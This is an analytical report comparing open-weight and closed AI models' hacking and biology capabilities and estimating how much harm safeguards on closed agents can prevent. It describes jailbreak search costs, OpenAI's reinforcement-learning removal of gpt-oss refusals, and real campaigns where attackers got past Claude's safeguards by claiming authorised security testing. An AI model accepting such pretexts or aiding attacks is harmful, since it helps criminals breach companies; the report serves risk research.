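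The security company Irregular tested a copy of K3 on machines it controlled. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short technical tasks. K3 was also the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored 0% on this test at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve challenges in early 2026, so K3's first success came roughly half a year after theirs. On FrontierCyber, where models search for flaws in real targets, K3 made progress but had no verified success. Irregular thinks K3 has enough security knowledge and that its main weakness is reliability over a long operation.

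K3 did better on general benchmarks than on hacking, possibly because of distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's closed models. If Moonshot did this and mostly collected answers about general knowledge and programming, K3 would have learned less about hacking. In that case, safeguards that stop a closed model from writing exploits could also keep exploits out of the material that competitors copy, a benefit that the formula in the previous section leaves out. But this argument rests on an allegation and a guess about the training data, and Z.ai soon showed that an open-weight developer can improve a model's hacking in other ways.

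### The models that followed

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from further training, which included practice at finding flaws in controlled environments.

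Z.ai published its own comparison in *GLM-5.3* (2026). Axios identifies the Anthropic model in the table below as Fable 5, while eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* identifies it as Mythos 5.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits in V8) | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
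| ExploitGym (exploits built in six hours, out of 869 tasks) | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as the closed models at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. The ratio of its score to that of the better closed model was 1.01 on CyberGym, 0.70 on ExploitBench and 0.44 on ExploitGym. An attacker usually needs an exploit, so a company that looked only at CyberGym would greatly underestimate how much capability its safeguards could still keep from attackers.

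GLM-5.2 scores 24.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's table. The jump from that score to GLM-5.3's took two months and did not require a new base model. GLM-5.3 is also easier to run than K3 because it has 753 billion parameters, about a quarter as many. A group that could not afford the hardware for K3 may be able to run GLM-5.3, which is better at building exploits.

The developer reported these figures for its own product, and Epoch AI's estimate is less favourable. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimates that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability in October 2026, was level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. On ExploitBench alone, GLM-5.3 scored close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which was only four months older.

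Moonshot AI followed in late October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and AISI treats it as representative of the best closed models of that month. The lag is four months if measured to October, when Moonshot opened the model to customers, or five to November, when the weights came out. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July, while open-weight models have become more capable.

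Closed models have also improved. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range. But Kovacs (2026) reported on 2 December, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had both beaten the hardest range AISI had built.

### Browsing, office work and general ability

The gap seems to be smaller for fraud, harassment and other misuse that involves no exploits. In Z.ai's comparison, the best open-weight models match or beat the closed ones at using software tools. On Toolathlon Verified, Kimi K3 scored 76.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.9% and Anthropic's model 74.7%. On AutomationBench, GLM-5.3 came first with 48.2%, two points ahead of Anthropic's model. Z.ai is a developer with an interest in the outcome, but it obtained the Toolathlon scores through that benchmark's official evaluation service.

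The lag is less well measured for agents that operate a browser or desktop through the screen. These agents have to interpret images, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes one test of visual reasoning, which uses 60 photographs of furniture in various stages of assembly. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on this test in September 2026. The photographs are very different from the screens these agents use, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that open-weight agents could be further behind in work that depends on images than in work they can do through text.

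The gap can disappear on indexes of general ability. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra, then about a month old, on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On AISI's ranges, however, K3.1 Pro was comparable to a closed model from June. Someone who relied only on the index might miss this difference and decide that OpenAI's safeguards no longer withheld anything.

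### Why the estimates differ

| Comparison | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones", by average progress | Almost 7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | "The Last Ones", by first completion | About 3 months |
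| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | All subjects | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | 4 to 5 months |

Task length explains part of the variation. An agent that makes a mistake on a short task can start again, but on a long one it has to notice the mistake and recover, or everything that depends on that step fails. Small differences in reliability therefore compound. If one model completes each step 98% of the time and another 94%, they look almost equal on any single step, but over 32 steps the first finishes 52% of the time and the second 14%. This fits what Irregular observed with K3 and AISI observed with GLM-5.2.

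Another cause is that developers can train for public tests. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ and strong models already score near the top of SWE-Bench, which leaves little room for a gap. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, and on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

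Benchmarks on which models score near the maximum can hide differences between closed models too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that GPT-5.5 once looked close to Mythos Preview partly because many of the tests in use had this problem. Harder tests later showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. CyberGym may also be hiding differences, since every leading model now scores about 80% on it.

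The tests may also understate what open-weight models can do. AISI did no special elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model, on the open-weight models, so it thinks its results are slightly too low. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. More running time can also improve results. On ExploitGym, Kimi K3 built 36 exploits in two hours and 70 in six. A patient misuser with a good scaffold could get more from these models than a government tester running a standard set-up.

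Closed developers sometimes don't release their most capable models, as Epoch AI points out, so the gap between open-weight models and the best models in existence is larger than the published estimates. This matters for forecasting what open developers will eventually match, but less for the value of commercial safeguards, because customers can't misuse a model that no company sells.

A reasonable estimate is that open agents lag closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, with a lag near seven months more likely for attacks that take many steps. The three-month figure for Kimi K3 depends on a single successful run.

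### The most that safeguards can withhold

UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed models without the system-level safeguards that the commercial versions have, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The gap between K3 and the closed models is therefore the extra capability that a misuser with K3 would gain from a closed agent without these safeguards. Even perfect safeguards can't withhold more than that, because K3 already provides the rest.

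This is the case in the previous section's formula where the safeguards block every attempt (*b* = 1) and every blocked misuser switches (*s* = 1). The share of harm prevented is then 1 − *r*, and the Kimi K3 results give four different values for this share.

| Measure | Best US closed models | Kimi K3 | *r* | Most that safeguards can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full completions of "The Last Ones" | 65% | 10% | 0.15 | 85% |
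| Average steps reached | 28.5 | 17 | 0.60 | 40% |
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 0.42 | 58% |
| Arbitrary code execution | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 | 100% |

The right row to use depends on the misuser. A beginner who wants to take over a company's network but can't do any of the work gets nothing from an attack that stops at step 17, so full completions are the best measure. An experienced criminal could continue from where K3 gets stuck, so the number of steps is more relevant. By that measure, safeguards can withhold at most 40% of what the closed agent would contribute. Steps are a crude measure, though, since the later ones may be harder.

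Real safeguards don't block every attempt. If they block 80% of attempts and everyone who is blocked switches to K3, they prevent 68% of completed attacks, compared with 85% if they blocked every attempt. They can prevent more than this only if some misusers don't switch.

The samples are small. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and zero successes in 41 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of a few percent. The difference between K3 and the closed models is too large to be due to chance alone, but *r* for full completions could easily be 0.05 or 0.4.

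Repeated attempts shrink the gap further. If K3 has a 10% chance on each run and the runs are independent, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success, the same chance as one run of the closed agent. At GLM-5.2's prices, ten runs would cost about $460. If the misuser could make ten runs with the closed agent too, success would be almost certain, and *r* would rise from 0.15 to about 0.65. The test's low *r* therefore applies best to attacks where the misuser gets only one chance.

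The limit also changes with each release. On ExploitBench, it was 58% for Kimi K3 in July and about 30% for GLM-5.3 in August, according to Z.ai's figures. For the kind of attack in AISI's three new ranges, K3.1 Pro does about as well as Mythos 5, so safeguards on Mythos 5 can now withhold little from a misuser who can run K3.1 Pro. But safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra can still withhold the ability to complete AISI's hardest range.

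### From a cyber range to a real network

Kimi K3's 10% success rate on "The Last Ones" was measured under conditions that favor the attacker, so it is not an estimate of how often K3 would break into a real company. The agent starts with access to the network, which a real attacker first has to obtain, and the designers made sure that a path through the network exists. Nobody defends the network, no security software blocks the agent, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it access.

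Defenders would lower the success rates of both kinds of agent, but not necessarily by the same proportion. If they have a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps, an agent escapes notice throughout the attack about 19% of the time. The closed agent's success rate then falls from 65% to about 13% and K3's from 10% to about 2%, which leaves *r* at 0.15. But a less reliable agent probably makes more failed attempts, which set off alarms. If the chance of catching K3 at each step is 10%, while the closed agent's stays at 5%, K3's success rate falls to about 0.3% and *r* to about 0.03. Active defence could therefore make safeguards on closed agents more valuable than the range results imply, because misusers could no longer make up for a weaker agent by repeatedly attacking the same target.

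An agent that succeeds against one network in 300 is of little use to an attacker with a particular victim in mind, but it could be profitable for a criminal who doesn't care which company they hit and can cheaply attack thousands. Tests on the range don't show how many real networks are as weak as the simulated one.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attack needed only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 didn't have to discover the flaws, because it worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and an exploit is only one part of an attack. Still, this was current software in everyday use, and an attacker could have done the same with a downloaded model, regardless of the safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

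## Tests of what the safeguards stop

In July 2026, CAISI tested whether safeguards on closed agents stop people from using the agents to build exploits. It gave each agent ten tasks from ExploitBench and counted how many turns the agent completed before it refused or a safeguard blocked it, up to a limit of 300. GLM-5.2 never refused.

CAISI tested the safeguards on the public versions of Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the companies' classifiers switched on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added protection, much as someone with a private copy would. GLM-5.2 still had its refusal training, which a misuser could remove, so people could misuse it at least as easily as the results show.

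The number of turns an agent completes before it stops is only a rough guide to how much it helps a misuser. An agent that stops at turn 2 has given almost no help, but one that stops at turn 200 may already have found a way to crash the program, which an expert could develop into a finished exploit.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the open agent GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed agent, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. In the formula *b* × (1 − *s* × *r*), *b* is the share of attempts that the safeguards block. It seems to be close to 1 for people who simply ask Opus 4.7 for help with hacking, although the same refusals would also stop a defender.

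### Refusing questions and refusing work

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on 30 single requests for hacking help, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. On this test alone, GLM-5.2 would seem fairly well protected against misuse by hackers.

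This is probably because the purpose was clear from the questions but not from the exploit tasks. To build an exploit, an agent reads source code, writes small test programs and works out why they crash, just as a developer does when repairing the same flaw. Refusal training teaches a model to recognise requests that look harmful, and few of these steps look harmful individually. A closed agent's monitors can assess the whole session instead.

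OpenAI's models showed the same pattern a year earlier. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release. It scored zero on long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them, but it never refused in the hacking tests. The commercial version of o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, refused only 0.7% of the time in those tests. So in mid-2025, a hacker would have avoided very few refusals by switching from o3 to gpt-oss. The large difference that SaferAI found in 2026 depends on protections that closed developers have strengthened since then.

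Question-based tests can rank open-weight models above closed ones. In *aiXamine* (2026), a set of automated safety tests, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, while Claude 4.5 scored 98.5, GPT-5 90.2 and Gemini 3 70.4. These scores are useful to a business that wants to offer Qwen3.5 to its customers. They are weak evidence about misusers, who can alter the model, and the tests don't cover agent tasks.

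Other open-weight agents also did offensive work with little resistance. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack a simulated network. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow hacking tasks, mainly those that involved working out how a program functions without its source code, but AISI got past these refusals by trying a few more times.

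This makes switching to an open-weight model easier than it first appeared for the user with the web server, who may not need an altered copy because the ordinary download will often carry out the task. A hosted service could also be enough if the host adds no filters.

### Biology

Refusal training makes more of a difference in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, but much more often and in more detail than the US models. This was true with and without jailbreaks. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so some of the detailed answers may have been useless.

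GLM-5.2 did worse in SaferAI's test, where it refused none of the biology tasks. Those tasks were "dual-use", meaning that the same work can serve research or harm. CAISI chose its questions for their sensitivity, which may be why GLM-5.2 refused some of them. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro's built-in safeguards against requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and judged the safeguards brittle.

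Safety researchers sometimes switch to open-weight models themselves. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4-Pro to write or select 360 harmful requests for a test of closed models. Closed models often refused to rate the more technical requests, so the researchers used three open-weight models instead. Switching was easy for experts who needed text and already knew how to jailbreak a model, but it would be harder for an amateur who needs a working agent.

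### How much effort it takes to break a closed model's safeguards

Timm and colleagues work with FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In June and July 2026 they generated 1,000 jailbreaks by randomly combining publicly known kinds, and an experienced tester designed another 500. They tried these on closed models in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area. The costs below are their estimates of what an attacker with the team's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search. The figure for the two strongest models comes from the accompanying summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

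| Closed model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Someone with a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 can get answers to more than three-quarters of harmful requests in the area the jailbreak covers. For that person, *b* is below 0.25, so Grok's safeguards can prevent less than a quarter of the harm.

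Finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs less than an hour's rent on the processors that Hyperstack used to run Kimi K3. A misuser whom Claude refuses may therefore find it cheaper to switch to another closed model than to run an open-weight one privately. The switching argument is usually made about open-weight models, but a closed model also weakens Anthropic's safeguards for as long as it is poorly protected.

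Grok's developer can still fix the problem, and Timm and colleagues argue that other companies already use defences against the attacks that worked. But new versions aren't always better protected. Ten of the expert variants were universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none were in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, or one in every 330 variants. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that repeatedly adjust a prompt in response to the model's answers, because these cost much more to run. In *aiXamine*, Grok 4.1 scored 99 against one set of direct jailbreaks but 38 against an adaptive attack of this kind, and GPT-5's score fell from 99 to 75.

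In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that a team working with AI companies had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, including GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI agent from 2025. But over six months, the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort rather than more intelligent models, since a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance. FAR.AI also worked with OpenAI on GPT-5, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that GPT-5's safeguards against help with weapons were stronger than o3's.

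Needing seven hours of expert work to break the safeguards will stop most amateurs but not an organised group. People who can break a closed agent's safeguards can probably also run an open-weight agent, so the safeguards block fewer attempts by professionals, and the professionals they do block can switch to an open-weight agent. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that professionals and amateurs each make 500 attempts, and that blocked professionals all switch and do 80% as well while blocked amateurs give up. If the safeguards now block only half of the professionals' attempts but 95% of the amateurs', they prevent 50 attacks by professionals and 475 by amateurs. About 90% of the benefit comes from stopping amateurs, so a safeguard with a known jailbreak can still be worth having.

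The FAR.AI test also scored only written answers in chat. It did not run the models in an agent scaffold, so it can't show how often a misuser could get an agent to carry out a whole attack. Long tasks give a company more chances to notice misuse but also give a misuser more ways to disguise it, so the chat results could understate or overstate how well safeguards work on agents.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

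Tests of an open-weight model as released don't measure what a determined misuser could do by modifying it. OpenAI tried to measure this before it published gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build one as good from scratch. They then took the role of that attacker, using OpenAI's own training tools.

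They first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its general abilities.

They then tried to make the model more dangerous. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised material, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. For hacking, they gave it a command line and 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

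The biology comparison used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what a misuser might get by jailbreaking it. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than this version on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two did about equally well on average. So even perfect safeguards on o3 could have kept little biological help from a group able to modify gpt-oss as OpenAI did. Safeguards could still withhold some help on ChatGPT Agent, a more capable system that OpenAI already had and treated as "High" risk in biology.

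The extra training did much less for hacking. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. None of the models completed any simulated network without hints. The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools and abandoned promising approaches, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could pay for that many attempts to find flaws in a private copy of some software, but the same number on a live system would probably attract attention.

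OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to find out how much risk the release would add. The modified version was generally the best at biology. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unmodified version did without browsing. Wallace and colleagues did not modify the competing models, so the study probably exaggerates the modified version's lead over what a misuser could make from them.

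These results helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" level in biology or hacking even after this training. OpenAI therefore had two arguments for release: the worst version fell short of that level, and it added little to what misusers already had. The second argument would have been much weaker alone because of risk creep, a concern Wallace and colleagues acknowledge.

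The result for hacking has not held for newer models. The further training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 more than doubled its ExploitBench score. Wallace and colleagues had used only 264 challenges, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and warned that they might have underestimated what more data could achieve. Few misusers could match Z.ai's resources, but a state might. Tests of an open-weight model as released could greatly underestimate *r* for such an attacker, where *r* is a misuser's success with the open-weight agent relative to the closed one.

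### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models

If open-weight developers could release models that lacked dangerous knowledge and were hard to retrain, *r* would fall and safeguards on closed agents would prevent more harm. Filtering the training data is the most promising way to make such models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main training run. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats than the others and did as well on unrelated tests.

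O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps. Earlier protections, which developers added after the main training run, typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that even a run of ten thousand steps takes only about ten hours on a single H200 processor and costs about $50. They put the cost of undoing the filter at under $100 for someone who already has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

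Getting the data may be the more serious obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection that researchers had built as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Creating that collection and its accompanying tests had cost more than $200,000. Someone who wanted truly dangerous material would probably need money and expert help to assemble it. Filtering therefore protects more when the relevant texts are rare or secret than when anyone can download them.

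Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the data are easy to obtain. They trained models that predict the properties of proteins, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the larger models clearly worse on viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on others. Training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for no more than about $80, even for the largest model. That model needed at least 30 times as much computing to restore as one with 150 million parameters. If that trend continued, undoing a filter on a model as large as Kimi K3 could be expensive, but these experiments are much too small to establish that.

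More precise filters may work better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the tokens that carry the unwanted knowledge. For the largest models tested, removing documents left a model about as good at the filtered subject as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computing power. Removing tokens lowered that figure to less than 1/7,000. These figures measure how much filtering reduces what a model learns in training, not how much a misuser must spend to teach it the subject afterwards.

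Mild filtering of training data may achieve almost nothing. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for harmful content and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues still found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. A model can evidently learn enough from half of a large body of text.

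Agents are also harder to safeguard because they can look things up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models used it well. Another method, circuit breaking, made models worse at using such passages by disrupting how they process harmful material. But none of the defences they tested withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could also find the passage with an ordinary search engine, which limits how much the model adds. An agent that can find and combine dozens of papers may add more than their single-passage test implies.

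Filtering also has to be widespread to protect anyone. If only one leading developer filters its data, a misuser can download another developer's model.

### Measuring what people achieve

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists three main ways to assess misuse risk: automated tests, attacks by experts, and uplift trials, which measure how much an AI system helps people do something. The evidence above comes from the first two, so it covers what models will do and how experts get round their safeguards, but not what an ordinary misuser would achieve after a refusal.

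An uplift trial could narrow this gap. Researchers would randomly assign similar people to use either a closed agent with its public safeguards or an open-weight agent with none, then give everyone the same harmless stand-in for an attack, such as breaking into a simulated network. If the open-weight group did better, the closed agent's safeguards would be hindering misusers more than its extra ability helped them.

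That comparison would still not measure the value of the safeguards, which depends on what would happen if the company removed them while the open-weight agent remained available. To measure this, the researchers could let both groups use the open-weight agent whenever they liked. One group would also have the closed agent with its safeguards, and the other would have it without them. The difference in success between the groups would then account for people who switch agents and people who use both together.

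If 30% of participants succeeded without the safeguards and 15% with them, such a trial would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The choice of participants would matter as much as their number. Zhang proposes that evaluators describe the attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Testing computer science students for one afternoon could show how much safeguards hinder beginners, but the result would not apply to a criminal group with months to work and its own servers.

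Even a well-designed trial would miss some of the effect of monitoring and bans. Real misusers might fear that a company will report them or that the police will trace their account. Volunteers have no reason to fear this because they have permission to attack the simulated network.

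## Reported attacks and the models the attackers used

Criminals' and spies' choices of agent are the most direct evidence on whether attackers switch from commercial to open-weight agents. Unlike volunteers in a trial, who use the agent that researchers give them, these attackers pick their own and risk losing their accounts, or worse, if a company notices them. However, outsiders usually learn which agent an attacker chose only when the attacker makes a mistake.

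### The campaign that began on 25 September 2026

On 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker began using AI agents to break into shopping websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October the agents had attacked more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). The hacker gave instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and the agents did the rest of the work themselves. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours.

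A researcher at the security company NorForge discovered the campaign while searching the web for unprotected control panels of Cairn, a free program that coordinates several agents working towards one goal. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre Fagerland, 2026) describes more than 20 panels that criminals were probably using and links 14 of them to this hacker or group. The attacker seems to have wanted lasting access to shops and their payment systems in order to make money from it later. Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took. Deere found no sign that anyone had read sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the agents had reached only a separate site with product support pages.

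Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $4 per site attacked and $50 per successful break-in. The agents failed more than 90% of the time, but the failures hardly mattered at that price because the hacker did not need to get into any particular company.

It is less clear which models the hacker used. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, attributes the attacks to a combination of DeepSeek and Claude Code "models". But Claude Code is Anthropic's programming scaffold, and users can connect it to other companies' models, including DeepSeek's. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний*, reports that the names of the worker processes suggest DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was running together with Claude Code. The simplest explanation is that the hacker ran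 DeepSeek's model in Claude Code. In that case, Claude models received no requests for Anthropic's safeguards to block. But the hacker may also have sent some requests to Claude. Nobody has published the bills that would show which models the hacker used, and the $5,000 figure is an estimate made without them.

Reuters mentions no refusal or ban that interrupted the work, and the agents were still attacking new sites three weeks after they started. If they ran only on DeepSeek's model, the American companies' safeguards had no effect on this large criminal campaign.

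In September, the security company Gambit described similar attacks in which agents, using Cairn and two other free programs, broke into at least 25 companies and stole more than 600,000 payment card records. In November, Zorz (2026) reported in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that Chinese-speaking attackers using Cairn had gained access to or obtained data from 10 of at least 19 organisations they targeted.

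### Attacks that went through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known earlier case, in which attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them.

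A state-sponsored group could presumably have run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no American company would have seen it. It probably chose Claude because Claude was better. In AISI's tests from that period, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking, a larger gap than in 2026. Anthropic cannot see what the group used after the bans.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered misuse the company had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state groups, criminals and sellers of spyware. The espionage group of 2025 had let agents carry out most of an attack while people only supervised. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) reports that this approach had since spread to every type of attacker Anthropic investigated.

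One group, whose activity matched that of the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. When security products detected its malware, the group used Claude to change the malware and send it out again. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A third group, probably based in Changsha, China, attacked about 50 organisations and had two undergraduates among its operators.

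According to Riley's summary, none of the break-ins used a new technique. Claude contributed labour by scouting and building tools for many victims at once. Open-weight models can also do much of this work, which makes blocking it on Claude less valuable. But an attacker handling dozens of victims at once needs an agent that rarely gets stuck, and Irregular found that Kimi K3 was weakest at working reliably over long tasks.

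Researchers outside the AI companies have also found attackers using Claude. The security company CrowdStrike studied four groups that were active between May and August 2026, one working in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, says the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. Their targets included health care organisations in Argentina and governments in Brazil and Colombia. All four groups got round the models' safeguards, often by presenting the attack as an authorised security test, as the espionage group had done with Claude a year earlier.

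Two further cases involve attackers with different levels of skill. In June, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a beginner had used Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents to break into 14 companies. In October, *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (The Hacker News, 2026) described an attacker who used Claude Code in a campaign thatincluded getting into the administration pages of 429 WordPress sites and taking more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations. As with the September campaign, knowing that the attacker used Claude Code is not enough to establish which model they used.

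The case for safeguards rests largely on the assumption that they stop nearly all amateurs. The beginner's success is some evidence against this, since this person had no special skill at jailbreaking and still reached 14 companies. But a single case doesn't show how many amateurs the safeguards stop.

### Attackers who changed models

The clearest account of an attacker choosing between models comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It studied a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who attacked more than 460 targets in 2026 using both AI and manual methods. The hacker had set up Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and several Chinese models, but used DeepSeek for the autonomous attacks, running it in a free scaffold called Hermes Agent.

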